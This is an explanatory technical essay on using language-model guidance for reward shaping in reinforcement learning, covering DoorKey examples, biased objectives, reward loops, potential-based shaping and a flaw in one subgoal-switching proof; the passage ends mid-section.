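# Mistaken language-model guidance in reward shaping, and whether annealing removes its effect on the trained policy

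## How does a language model's knowledge enter an agent's learning signal, and what would a permanent bias be?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a number called the reward, and the agent gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Training goes badly when reward is rare. One remedy is reward shaping, which gives the agent an extra signal along the way. In the last few years, researchers have begun to take that signal from large language models, whose training text includes a lot about keys, doors and mazes.

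Language models also make mistakes about keys, doors and mazes. The usual precaution is annealing, in which the designer lowers the weight of the extra signal during training, normally to zero, so that only the environment's reward counts by the end. Whether this removes the mistakes' effect on the trained policy depends partly on the meaning of "bias", which can refer to at least three different outcomes.

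### A key, a door and a goal

In DoorKey, a MiniGrid grid world, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green goal square. It has five useful actions: turn left, turn right, step forward, pick up, and toggle, which opens the door. Only reaching the goal gives a reward, equal to 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). With 100 steps allowed, an agent that arrives on step 20 gets 0.82. An agent that finds the key and opens the door but then runs out of time gets 0, the same as one that only turns in place. This is the true reward, which people use to judge the final policy.

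The state is the situation at a given step: where the agent stands and which way it faces, where the key is, whether the door is locked. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The agent's aim is a high discounted return, the sum of all rewards to come, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor γ slightly below 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

At γ = 0.99, the 0.82 that arrives on the twentieth step counts for about 0.68 at the start.

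The value V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s under its current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. Their difference is the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. For an agent that holds the key and faces the locked door, toggling should have a positive advantage and turning away a negative one. The agent has to estimate these numbers, and it does so with a critic, a second learned function that predicts future reward from experience. The policy then moves along the policy gradient,

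∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π_θ(a|s) · A(s, a) ],

where J is the expected return, θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, and E is the average over the states and actions that the agent actually meets. In words: make an action more likely if its advantage is positive, less likely if it is negative, and by more when the advantage is large.

Most experiments on language-model guidance use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps these advantages but clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, commonly to within 20 per cent of 1. Moving the probability beyond that range doesn't improve the objective further, so a single batch of experience cannot easily change the policy much.

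### Why sparse reward teaches so little at first

Until the agent has reached the goal at least once, every return it has seen is 0. A critic that fits these returns predicts 0 everywhere, so each advantage is 0 − 0 and the update is zero whatever the agent did. In practice, a new critic has random errors, so the estimates are rarely exactly zero and the policy follows the errors. *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) describes early advantages under sparse reward as near zero or very noisy at most time steps, even when the agent is already acting sensibly.

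This matters more on larger grids. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on the true reward alone for 3,000 episodes, with ten random seeds. Over the last hundred episodes, the agents reached the goal 99.8% of the time on a 5×5 grid, but only 2.3% of the time on an 8×8 grid with the same rules, presumably because agents moving at random there rarely complete the full sequence of key, door and goal. Hand-designed and hand-tuned bonuses raised the 8×8 figure to 100%.

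That gap is the reason to use a shaping signal. Hand-tuning one needs someone who knows the task, though, and a language model looks like a cheap substitute. In the same experiments, a single request to Claude Haiku 4.5 for a reward function brought the 8×8 success rate to 58.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points. With a spread that wide, some functions nearly solved the task and others barely helped. Wang and colleagues attribute about 96% of the variance to the function the model happened to write rather than to luck in training, although their interval for that share runs from 66 to 100%.

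Plans may be no more dependable than reward code. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, asked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to break 20 MiniGrid tasks into subgoals and compared its answers with hand-written ones. The model's plans covered 54.8% of the hand-written subgoals. The average plan had eight subgoals, 5.3 of which matched none of the hand-written ones. The researchers matched subgoals by shared words, so a correct subgoal in unusual wording counted as a miss, and the real figures may be somewhat better. Even so, such systems are likely to receive a fair amount of wrong guidance.

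### Where the model's output can enter

A language-model prior is whatever the model supplies about a task before or during training, such as plans, subgoals, scores or preferred actions. A prior affects the agent only after a designer connects it to the training loop, and there are five common places to do so.

The simplest is an added reward. At each step the agent trains on

r + w · f,

where r is the true reward, f is a number that comes from the language model, and w is the shaping weight. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version of this: a prompt at every step yields a reward, and a coefficient scales it before it joins the environment's own. The trouble starts when f tracks something only loosely related to the task. One function in the experiments of Wang and colleagues gave +0.02 for every step forward. Fifty such steps add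 up to 1.00, which is more than the goal itself can give, and the agent learned to walk in circles. It reached the goal about 5% of the time.

A language model can also score states by estimating how close each one is to the goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) calls such a score, Φ(s), a heuristic of the goodness of a state. The agent then receives the discounted change in the score, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This is called potential-based shaping, and it carries guarantees that an arbitrary bonus lacks. The scores can still be as wrong as any reward. For example, a model that scored states by straight-line distance to the goal would give high scores to the floor just short of the dividing wall, because the goal is right behind it, and low scores to the far corner where the key lies.

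The language model's knowledge can also enter later in the training loop, through the advantage A. In simplified form, the training signal for MIRA, Nourzad and Joe-Wong's agent, is A + ξU, where U measures how well an action matches stored plans and ξ is the shaping weight for this channel. This changes the policy update but not the reward. Plans from Google's Gemma 3 included a check of the door after every pickup. The checks do no harm in themselves, but they use up steps, and in DoorKey every step lowers the final reward.

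Another group of methods treats the language model as a teacher. They add to the training objective a penalty that grows as the agent's action probabilities depart from the model's, so each update pulls the policy towards the model's preferred actions. LLM4Teach, a 2023 system that Nourzad and Joe-Wong use for comparison, distils a language model into the agent in this way and needs its advice on every transition in a training batch. *LaGO* (2026) describes a related Bayesian method by Yan and colleagues, which uses the language model's action distribution as the prior for the agent's.

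Frozen Lake, another small grid task, illustrates how a teacher can go wrong. The agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes, and its moves often carry it sideways. Nourzad and Joe-Wong told their language model to assume no slipping, and it returned a table with one action for each square along a short, safe-looking path. On the standard sixteen-square map, that path runs down between two holes, where the usual slipping rule drops the agent into one or the other two times out of three. The designers chose to leave out slipping, so this wasn't the model's error, but the agent gets the same bad advice either way. MIRA uses such tables as stored plans. An agent pulled strongly towards the table's actions would keep heading for the gap.

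The most forceful option changes the action probabilities themselves. Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, blend two distributions on a key-and-door task,

P_final = (1 − H) · P_LLM + H · P_agent,

where H runs from 0 to 1 and measures the language model's uncertainty. If the model's output is confident, it dominates the choice of action; if it spreads its probability evenly, the agent's own policy decides. The weak point is a confident mistake, which gets the most weight of all. The experiments of Bhatta and colleagues put little strain on this point, because they had first fine-tuned their model on optimal paths until it agreed with a planner in 99.17% of states. An off-the-shelf model would not come close to that.

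MIRA also has a direct channel, which penalizes discouraged actions just before the policy turns its scores into probabilities. Nourzad and Joe-Wong document the kind of wrong warning that could pass through it. They gave two language models a description of an agent that had searched thoroughly and could see no key. The agent cannot observe its own inventory, so it was probably already carrying the key. Gemini's answer treated the search as unfinished and discouraged toggling, the only action that opens the door.

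Terminology varies across these channels. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reserves "reward shaping" for terms added to the reward and puts changes to the gradient or to action selection in a separate class. Nourzad and Joe-Wong speak of advantage shaping and Bhatta and colleagues of policy shaping, so it is more convenient to use "shaping signal" for any extra learning signal on top of the true reward. The narrow definition is still useful because a theorem about added rewards does not automatically hold for a term in the advantage. Bahrpeyma also distinguishes methods that replace the reward altogether, which may leave no separate true reward in training for the agent to return to.

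A method can avoid all five channels. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) places the model's hints among the agent's observations, and the agent learns from ordinary reward how much to use them. The paper argues that guidance which modifies rewards or learning objectives has to be consistently accurate. Annealing the guidance's weight to zero would relax that requirement. The guidance would only have to be good enough to get the agent started, provided that the effects of its errors disappear along with it.

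### What "biased" can mean

When an agent trained with wrong guidance does badly on the true reward, it may still have optimised its training signal perfectly well. In Bahrpeyma's notation, the agent trains on R + F but is judged on R alone, and the objective is biased if the best policy for R + F differs from the best policy for R. The circling DoorKey agent is one example. Bahrpeyma recounts a much older one from 1998, in which a bicycle-riding agent circled to collect its reward for progress and never reached the goal. More training does not help, and a better algorithm may only find the circles sooner. Setting the shaping weight to zero removes this bias, more or less by definition, because the objective is then the true reward again.

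The learner's parameters do not reset when the guidance weight falls to zero. Bias left by history means that the objective is now correct but the policy stays near what the earlier, mistaken signal taught it. Suppose a wrong warning has taught an agent almost never to toggle. After the warning stops, the door stays shut and every return is 0, so the advantages provide no more learning signal than they did at the start of training. An untrained agent picks toggle about one time in seven by chance, but this agent might pick it only one time in ten thousand. It is at or very near a stationary point, a policy at which the expected update is zero, even though far better policies exist.

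The mildest effect of mistaken guidance is that the agent learns more slowly but still reaches the right policy. Hounwanou and colleagues consider whether a guided agent converges to the right policy separately from whether it learns faster than an unguided one. They conclude that when a language model's scores are used in potential-based form, a poor score "can only slow learning, not corrupt the fixed point". This conclusion concerns which policies are optimal and sets no limit on how slow learning may become, so a real training run could use up its budget before the agent learns the right policy.

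At the end of that budget, all three can produce the same flat curve at a low success rate. One can detect bias in the objective by finding the best policy for the combined signal and scoring it on the true reward. The natural test for the other two is to keep training with the guidance weight at zero, alongside an agent that never received the guidance. If the gap between the two agents closes, the cause was slow learning. A permanent bias in the strict sense means that the gap never closes, however long training on the true reward continues, so no finite experiment can quite establish one. Comparing only against an unguided agent can also hide a lasting error from the guidance. The unguided agent succeeds 2.3% of the time on the 8×8 grid, so a guided agent with such an error could still do much better.

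These readings are hard to separate in a comparison by Nourzad and Joe-Wong, who trained the same agent with stored plans from several language models. Plans from OpenAI's o4-mini led to the highest final return, while the agent trained with Gemma 3's plans, which included needless checks, did poorly. With plans from Claude Sonnet 4, the agent improved, flattened out and later recovered, which looks like slow learning. MIRA's shaping weight falls towards zero during training, so bias in the objective should have largely faded by the end of each run. The return curves don't show whether the Gemma agent was stuck or just learning slowly.

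## When does a mistaken signal of constant weight change the policy that training settles on?

MIRA's shaping weight falls during training, so its agents face a slightly different problem at every update. With a constant weight the problem stays the same, and we can work out which policy training settles on if we assume that it finds the best policy for the signal it receives. Some mistakes in the signal do not change that policy. Whether a mistake does depends on how large it is relative to the true difference between actions, and on how often the agent can collect it.

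### A single choice

Suppose the agent chooses once between two actions, and the right one brings 0.2 more true reward. A language model mistakenly attaches a bonus of 0.3 to the wrong one. With shaping weight w, the wrong action gains 0.3w, so it becomes the better choice once

0.3w > 0.2, that is, w > 2/3.

The agent still learns the right action at w = 0.6, even though the model is wrong, but at w = 0.7 it learns the wrong action and loses the full 0.2. Raising the weight further does not increase the loss.

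A mistaken signal is therefore most likely to change the policy where two actions have nearly equal returns, which is common in tasks with a distant goal. Suppose a DoorKey agent is about to reach the goal on step 20 of 100, for a reward of 0.82. One wasted step lowers that reward by 0.009, and the extra step of discounting at γ = 0.99 lowers its value by roughly another 0.008. An added reward of 0.02 for a needless check of the door would be more than the combined loss, so the agent would learn to check.

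Wang and colleagues measured a jump of this kind with a signal that doesn't come from a language model. For comparison, they trained agents on the 5×5 DoorKey grid, which agents solve easily without help, and added random network distillation, a bonus for unfamiliar states. With a coefficient of 0.01 on the bonus, the agents reached the goal 100% of the time. Raising the coefficient tenfold, to 0.1, cut that to 14.8%, and at 0.5 it was 4.5%. The bonus isn't quite a constant signal, because it shrinks as states become familiar.

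### Many choices

An added reward usually pays out more than once. Let F be the language model's reward at each step, somewhere between 0 and F_max. For any policy π, write V(π) for its expected true return from the start and G(π) for the expected discounted sum of F. The agent trains on V(π) + wG(π). If π* is the best policy for the true reward and π_w the best for the combined signal, then π_w must do at least as well as π* on the combined signal:

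V(π_w) + wG(π_w) ≥ V(π*) + wG(π*).

Rearranging gives the loss in true return:

V(π*) − V(π_w) ≤ w[G(π_w) − G(π*)] ≤ wF_max/(1 − γ).

The last step holds because every policy collects between 0 and F_max + γF_max + γ²F_max + … = F_max/(1 − γ). If F can be negative, the difference between its maximum and minimum replaces F_max.

The middle expression is more informative than the final bound. It shows that the loss from a mistake is at most the extra bonus that the trained policy collects beyond what the best policy would have collected. If both policies collect a wrong bonus equally, it does no harm. A one-time bonus of 0.2 for picking up a useless object can cause a loss of at most 0.2w, however long the episode is. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction in words. They say that a one-time milestone bonus can still change what the agent prefers, but that repeated bonuses are worse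 in a task that ends at the goal, because the agent can collect more of them by delaying the end.

The bound guarantees little when bonuses repeat. At γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so a bonus of 0.02 per step could in principle cause a loss of 2, while the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, a designer would have to keep wF_max under 0.001, and a signal that weak probably wouldn't speed up learning much. Most mistakes will cause a much smaller loss than this worst case, but loops are the main exception.

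### Loops

Suppose that an agent can earn a mistaken bonus of 0.05 on every second step by going back and forth. At w = 1 and γ = 0.99 the loop is worth

0.05 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 0.05/(1 − γ²) ≈ 2.5.

Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the best policy for the combined signal never goes there. The weight would have to drop below about 0.4 before even an adjacent goal was worth more than the loop, and below about 0.24 for a goal 50 steps away, which is worth only about 0.6 after discounting. A lower discount factor doesn't necessarily help. At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth just 0.26, but a goal 20 steps away is worth only 0.12.

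The best-known loop comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which the agent was at first rewarded for driving towards its goal but not punished for driving away. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote the result that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each lap that took it towards the goal and lost none on the rest. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known failures of this type to shaping rewards that are not potential-based.

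The circling DoorKey agent, which received 0.02 for every forward step, fell into the same kind of loop. Wang and colleagues call this fault reward flooding, one of two they found repeatedly in the generated functions. The other is misunderstanding the environment, as when a function uses the wrong number for an action, so its bonus rewards some other behaviour.

On several tasks, agents trained with the generated functions did worse than agents trained without guidance. The table gives average success rates from these experiments, in which the shaping reward was never phased out.

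| Task | True reward only | One request to Claude Haiku 4.5 | Hand-designed bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.9% |
| LavaGap (avoid lava on the way to the goal) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms (find the goal across several rooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 17.7% |

On FourRooms the human designers did even worse than the language model, so bad shaping is not peculiar to machines.

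Longer training helps distinguish a biased objective from slow learning. When Wang and colleagues extended training by half, to 4,500 episodes, the average for one-request functions barely changed on the 8×8 DoorKey grid, at 57.9% against 58.3%. On KeyCorridor, a harder task, it rose from 31.2% to 54.8%. Slow learning seems to explain much of the shortfall on KeyCorridor but little of it on DoorKey. The flat DoorKey result doesn't prove that every failed function had a bad optimum, because an agent would also stay stuck if the bonus were too weak to lead it to a first success.

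Fuller instructions made bad functions rarer. With a complete description of the actions and data fields and a list of common faults, a single request to Haiku raised the 8×8 success rate to 79.2%. Claude Opus 5 reached 91.1% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 99.5%. On KeyCorridor, Haiku reached 52.1%, Claude Opus 5 84.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 62.7%, so the problem remains even with better models.

Designers can also check for a high shaped reward alongside a low success rate, which is a symptom of a biased objective. Wang and colleagues had their system warn the language model whenever the average shaped reward exceeded 0.5 while success stayed under 20%. The warning caught flooding, but it may also have flagged functions that were just slow to improve success. In a rerun with three seeds, turning the warning off raised KeyCorridor success from 71% to 100%.

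### When the signal makes a short episode attractive

Per-step penalties can have the reverse effect, giving the agent more total reward if it ends the episode early. Nazir and Banerjee (2025) report a possible example in *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*. Their agent drove one car among 50 vehicles on a simulated four-lane highway until it crashed or reached 40 steps. They supplemented its reward with feedback from hand-written rules that stood in for a human trainer. One set of rules was balanced, one aggressive and one reckless.

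| Rules behind the feedback | Average true reward per episode | Average steps before the episode ended |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 28.472 | 40 |
| Aggressive | 5.863 | 7 |
| Reckless | 1.840 | 3 |

The true reward per step was about 0.7 with balanced feedback, 0.8 with aggressive and 0.6 with reckless, so nearly all of the loss came from short episodes. The rules suggest why episodes were short. Under the reckless set, a step on a safe path with no lane change scores −4, or −3 at best with good speed, while the environment's penalty for a collision is only 1. A crash therefore loses less reward than one more step of careful driving. The rules also favour frequent lane changes, which presumably cause crashes whether or not the policy learns to exploit this difference.

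The size of the feedback matters as much as its direction. These rules add or subtract several points at every step, while the true reward is about 0.7. For almost any decision, the shaping weight was therefore far above the threshold described in the single-choice example above.

The study is weaker evidence about language models. Nazir and Banerjee also let Mistral 7B, a small language model, score the agent's driving in place of the rules. The resulting agent's results matched those of the agent with balanced feedback to three decimal places, both on the standard highway and in two harder scenarios. This suggests that the two agents drove identically. The study had no agent trained on the true reward alone, so it's hard to say whether the feedback contributed anything. Training also lasted only 10,000 steps, so the policies may not have settled.

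Two other results suggest that designers may not be able to tell from how feedback looks whether it will bias the objective. When the researchers first fitted a model to the feedback and used its predictions instead, aggressive feedback led to a reward of 29.431, slightly more than the balanced rules. On Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target and scores closer to zero are better, the reckless rules (−30.0) beat the balanced ones (−38.2), while the aggressive ones did much worse (−80.3).

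### A mistaken term in the advantage

MIRA adds its guidance to the advantage as ξU instead of to the reward. Let U lie between 0 and U_max, and let Q*(s, a) be the true return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Consider a policy that always picks the action with the highest Q*(s, a) + ξU(s, a). If it passes over the best action a* in favour of another action a, then

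Q*(s, a*) − Q*(s, a) ≤ ξ[U(s, a) − U(s, a*)] ≤ ξU_max.

So each decision gives up at most ξU_max of true return. The discounted sum of these losses is at most ξU_max/(1 − γ), the same bound as for an added reward. The threshold for changing a single choice is also the same. A mistaken U of 0.3 on an action that is worse by 0.2 changes the choice once ξ exceeds 2/3.

A mistaken signal still has different effects when it is added to the reward than when it is added to the advantage, because the critic learns to predict an added reward but isn't trained on the advantage term. With an added reward, the agent can plan ahead for mistaken bonuses, and may give up some other reward to cross a room to where they are plentiful. A term in the advantage affects only the current choice. The loop that was worth 2.5 as a stream of rewards adds at most 0.05 to any one decision when the same bonuses are added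 to the advantage.

Small nudges can still trap an agent if its critic's value estimates don't reflect how the agent behaves. Suppose the agent is next to a goal worth 1, facing the goal, and gets a nudge of 0.05 for turning. Stepping forward is worth 1. Turning away and back first would be worth 0.98, or 1.03 with the nudge. An agent that relied on Q* would turn, then face much the same choice again and keep turning forever, because Q* values each action as if the agent will behave optimally from the next step on.

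A critic that tracks the agent's actual behaviour prevents this. As the agent turns more often, the value it can expect after turning falls, until stepping forward looks better again. By the same arithmetic, the two actions look equally good under a policy that sometimes turns and sometimes steps forward, and that policy loses only about 3% of the goal's value. More generally, if training settles on a policy that is greedy with respect to its own accurately estimated action values plus ξU, the loss is at most ξU_max for each step of the best route. Over a 20-step route, a ξU_max of 0.05 could still add up to a loss of the goal's whole value.

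### A pull towards the model's own actions

Teacher methods work through a penalty, so the strength of the guidance is a penalty weight β. In each state, the agent maximises

Σ π(a|s)Q(s, a) − β Σ π(a|s) ln[π(a|s)/π_LLM(a|s)],

where both sums run over the actions and π_LLM is the language model's action distribution. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can gain nothing, so Q(s, a) − β ln[π(a|s)/π_LLM(a|s)] must be equal for all actions. Solving for the policy gives

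π(a|s) ∝ π_LLM(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β).

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2024) derives this form for agents that use a language model as a prior over actions.

There is no sharp threshold. Suppose the language model gives the right action a probability of 1%, and that action is worth 1 while the alternative is worth 0. The penalised policy chooses the right action about 7% of the time with β = 0.5 and about 99.6% of the time with β = 0.1, and the even split lies near β = 0.22. The outcome depends on how the difference in value divided by β compares with the logarithm of the model's odds against the right action. Because of the logarithm, a fairly small reduction in β can overcome even extreme overconfidence. If the model gave the right action one chance in a million, β = 0.07 would still produce an even split.

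If the language model assigns an action a probability of exactly zero, the trained policy does too, however valuable the action is, because the formula multiplies by π_LLM. For a single choice, the loss in true value is at most β ln[1/π_LLM(a*|s)], where a* is the right action. This bound is 0.46 when π_LLM(a*|s) is 1% and β = 0.1, and it grows without limit as π_LLM(a*|s) approaches zero.

In practice, a low probability can have the same effect as zero. In the value-based methods of Yan and colleagues, the agent draws a handful of candidate actions from the language model and chooses among them by their estimated values. The formula holds only as the number of candidates goes to infinity. With five candidates, an action with a probability of 1% appears in about 5% of the sets drawn, so the agent can't choose it more often than that, even where the formula gives 99.6%. The sampling also affects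 the value estimates, because the update uses the best next action among the candidates only. If the only good action in a state rarely appears among them, the agent will usually learn to treat that state as worthless.

Yan and colleagues accept this restriction to speed up learning. A household task in their experiments can have up to 50 possible actions, most of them irrelevant, and the language model removes many of these before learning starts. They report that such priors cut the number of samples needed in offline learning, where the agent learns from stored experience, by more than 90%. The restriction is worthwhile as long as the model's suggestions include the right action.

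The same formula applies to a common way of adjusting language models, which uses a penalty to keep the adjusted model close to a base model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment*, calculate what happens when the base model has a bias that the user dislikes. In their example, the base model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these answers at 1 and 2 respectively. With β = 1, the adjusted model still gives the slanted answer about 77% of the time, although the reward is correct and the optimisation is perfect. If the designer exaggerates the user's preference by scoring the answers 0 and 3, the slanted answer falls to 31%. With only two answers, this is the same as keeping the user's true values as scores and dividing β by three, because the formula depends only on the difference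 in score divided by β.

These percentages are calculations. Wang, Lin and colleagues ran experiments in which they steered two models with about eight billion parameters each while the models generated text, using two sets of prompts. They first tuned the strength of the ordinary reward, then replaced it with a version that separates good answers from bad ones more sharply. With one steering method, the replacement raised the average score on the original reward by 0.10 to 0.32 points in all four combinations of model and prompts, on top of the 0.31 to 2.11 points gained by steering with the ordinary reward. This improvement is only indirect support for the explanation that the penalty was holding back the user's preferences, because the researchers did not measure any particular bias in the base models.

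They exaggerate the reward instead of removing the penalty because a language model that drifts too far from its base stops producing fluent text. An agent in a grid world doesn't need to produce fluent text, so once it can reach the goal by itself, little prevents its designer from lowering β.

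## Can the signal be built so that the model's mistakes do not change the best policy?

Lowering the weight limits the harm from a mistaken signal. A designer can also construct the added reward so that its errors cancel over an episode, however large they are. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping has this property. It adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from s to s′, where the score Φ(s) is called the potential of s. Under certain important conditions, any policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it.

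### Why the scores cancel

Over an episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each score after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. After N steps, all that remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends and the scores stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their order doesn't change. A large weight doesn't change the order either, because wΦ is also a potential. If the weight changes during training, each score must be multiplied by the weight at that score's own time step.

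The agent also gains no net shaping reward by moving in a loop. At γ = 0.99, moving from a square with score 0 to one with score 0.05 gives a reward of 0.0495. Moving back gives −0.05 one step later, which discounts to −0.0495 and exactly cancels the gain.

The shaping rewards cancel only if the agent receives each one in full. Suppose a training system clips each reward to between −1 and 1. An agent could climb to a state with a score of 3 in three steps, gaining about 1 each time, then drop back to 0 in a single step that loses 1 instead of 3. It could repeat this loop for a net gain of about 2 each time. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation, stored experience and learned critics among the features of current systems that can affect whether such guarantees hold.

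The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) also has to be added to the reward. If a designer added it to the advantage instead, where MIRA adds its signal, the critic would not learn about the later terms that offset it, and the signal would keep favouring moves towards high-scoring states.

### Where the episode stops

Real episodes end, and then the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. One brings a true reward of 100 and has a score of 10, while the other brings no reward and has a score of 1,000. With shaping, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

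Setting the potential to zero in whichever state an episode ends fixes the problem. The last step then cancels whatever the agent has gained from high scores along the way. Grześ had earlier proposed withholding the shaping reward on the last step, but that leaves the score of the second-last state in the sum.

The rule also applies when an episode runs out of time. Suppose a designer sets the score to zero at the goal but not at the time limit. Suppose also that a language model mistakenly gives a score of 3 to the floor just short of DoorKey's dividing wall. An agent that waits there until step 100 keeps 3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.10. Reaching the goal on step 20 is worth 0.68, so the best policy for the shaped reward is to wait by the wall.

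### The prior as a starting guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two agents that each keep a table of estimated Q-values. One agent receives the shaping reward. The other does not, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. If both go through the same experiences, each update changes the two tables by the same amount. In the second agent's update, the higher value of the next state adds γΦ(s′) and the higher value of the current entry subtracts Φ(s), for a total of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping reward the first agent receives.

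The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between action values, so agents using those rules behave identically. In this form, the language model's score is a starting guess at how good each state is, which experience then overwrites.

Wiewiora's proof covers agents that learn tables of values. PPO has no such table, but something similar happens through its critic. A new critic predicts roughly 0 everywhere, so on a step without true reward the one-step advantage estimate is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the policy moves towards high scores. As long as the agent never reaches the goal, the correct value of each state under the shaped reward is −Φ(s). Once the critic has learned this, the estimate becomes

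[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] − γΦ(s′) + Φ(s) = 0.

The guidance fades as the critic learns, without any annealing. If the agent hasn't found the goal by then, it again has no useful signal, whether the scores were right or wrong.

### A progress score from a language model

Hounwanou and colleagues apply the theorem to a language model's judgement of progress. A planner breaks the task into subgoals, and the agent sees the current subgoal g along with the state s. The model rates how close s is to completing g, from 0 to 1, and the potential Φ(s, g) is that rating times a constant c. Their proposition is that, for any bounded Φ, the best policies for the shaped task are also best for the original one. This holds for any rule that moves the agent from subgoal to subgoal, provided the rule depends only on the state and the subgoal.

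They checked the result on a chain of three states. Stepping forward twice gives a reward of 1, while the other action gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the start. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to step forward both times, which has a value of 0.9. They then added four sets of scores and compared all the policies again.

| Scores | Value of the best policy with shaping | Best policy |
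|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.90 | forward, forward |
| All 1 | 0.71 | forward, forward |
| Reversed sign | 1.40 | forward, forward |
| Hostile, 10 to 20 times the true reward | −5.05 | forward, forward |

The check is less demanding than it looks. The 0.71 equals 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, so the final state kept its score of 1. Under Grześ's rule the value would have been −0.1. This error does no harm here because the chain has only one ending, and a positive score there only makes finishing more attractive. A final score below about −1.7 would have made it better never to finish.

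Hounwanou and colleagues also trained agents on a 6×6 DoorKey grid for 30,000 steps, with three random seeds. Plain PPO reached the goal in 28.1% of late episodes and the agent with subgoals in 9.3%. The intervals overlap, and PPO usually needs around 500,000 steps on this grid, so the gap is weak evidence that subgoals hurt performance. The run also doesn't test the proposition, because the researchers set c to 0; rating every step with a 14-billion-parameter model would have taken weeks on their hardware.

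The agent completed no subgoals in this run either. The completion check looked for phrases such as "unlock the door", but the model's plans contained lines like "Turn left to face east again". The agent kept its first subgoal for the whole episode, so the run never tested the switch from one subgoal to the next.

### When the subgoal changes

The proof breaks down at exactly that switch. In the published algorithm, the shaping reward for a step uses the old subgoal at both ends, and only afterwards does the agent move on to the new one. A step that completes g therefore pays γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), while the next step begins by subtracting Φ(s′, g′), where g′ is the new subgoal. These two scores of the same state don't match. Each switch leaves

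Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)

in the sum, discounted to the moment of the switch. The agent can influence whether and when this happens.

Suppose a goal worth 1 is two steps away, and the language model's plan is to pick up a ball and then reach the goal. The ball is useless, and fetching it takes one step and leaves the goal still two steps away. At γ = 0.99, the direct route has a true return of 0.99 and the detour 0.98. For the first subgoal, the model rates every state 0 until the agent holds the ball, and then 1. For the second subgoal, it rates that same state 0.5. With c = 1 and a score of zero at the goal, the direct route collects no net shaping reward. The detour collects a net 0.99 × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.50 because the rating drops when the subgoal changes. Its return in training is therefore 1.48, so the agent learns to fetch the ball and the proposition is false as stated.

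The ratings in this example are reasonable, and only the plan is mistaken. A subgoal that the agent has just completed should score high and a new one low, so switching between them will usually add a bonus. Useless subgoals also seem common, judging by the researchers' audit of Qwen's plans. The average plan has eight subgoals, so its seven switches could add up to 7c before discounting, and replanning during an episode adds more switches.

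The repair is to rate the new state with the new subgoal:

γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g).

Picking up the ball still adds 0.495, but the next step now subtracts the same amount after discounting. The detour is worth 0.98 again, less than the direct route. With a zero score at the end of the episode, the sum cancels along every path, however the planner chooses its subgoals. The repair also requires one fewer request to the language model at each switch, since the new state needs only one rating.

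### Advice about actions

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried to extend the guarantee to any advice. Potentials are awkward for advice about actions because the agent receives only the difference between the scores of neighbouring states. If an expert recommended the same action in two neighbouring states, both would score highly and the difference would be close to zero.

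Dynamic potential-based advice starts from the reward R† that the expert wants to give and learns a potential to match. This potential is a second value function, Φ(s, a), learned from −R† while the agent trains. The agent receives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), computed from the latest estimates.

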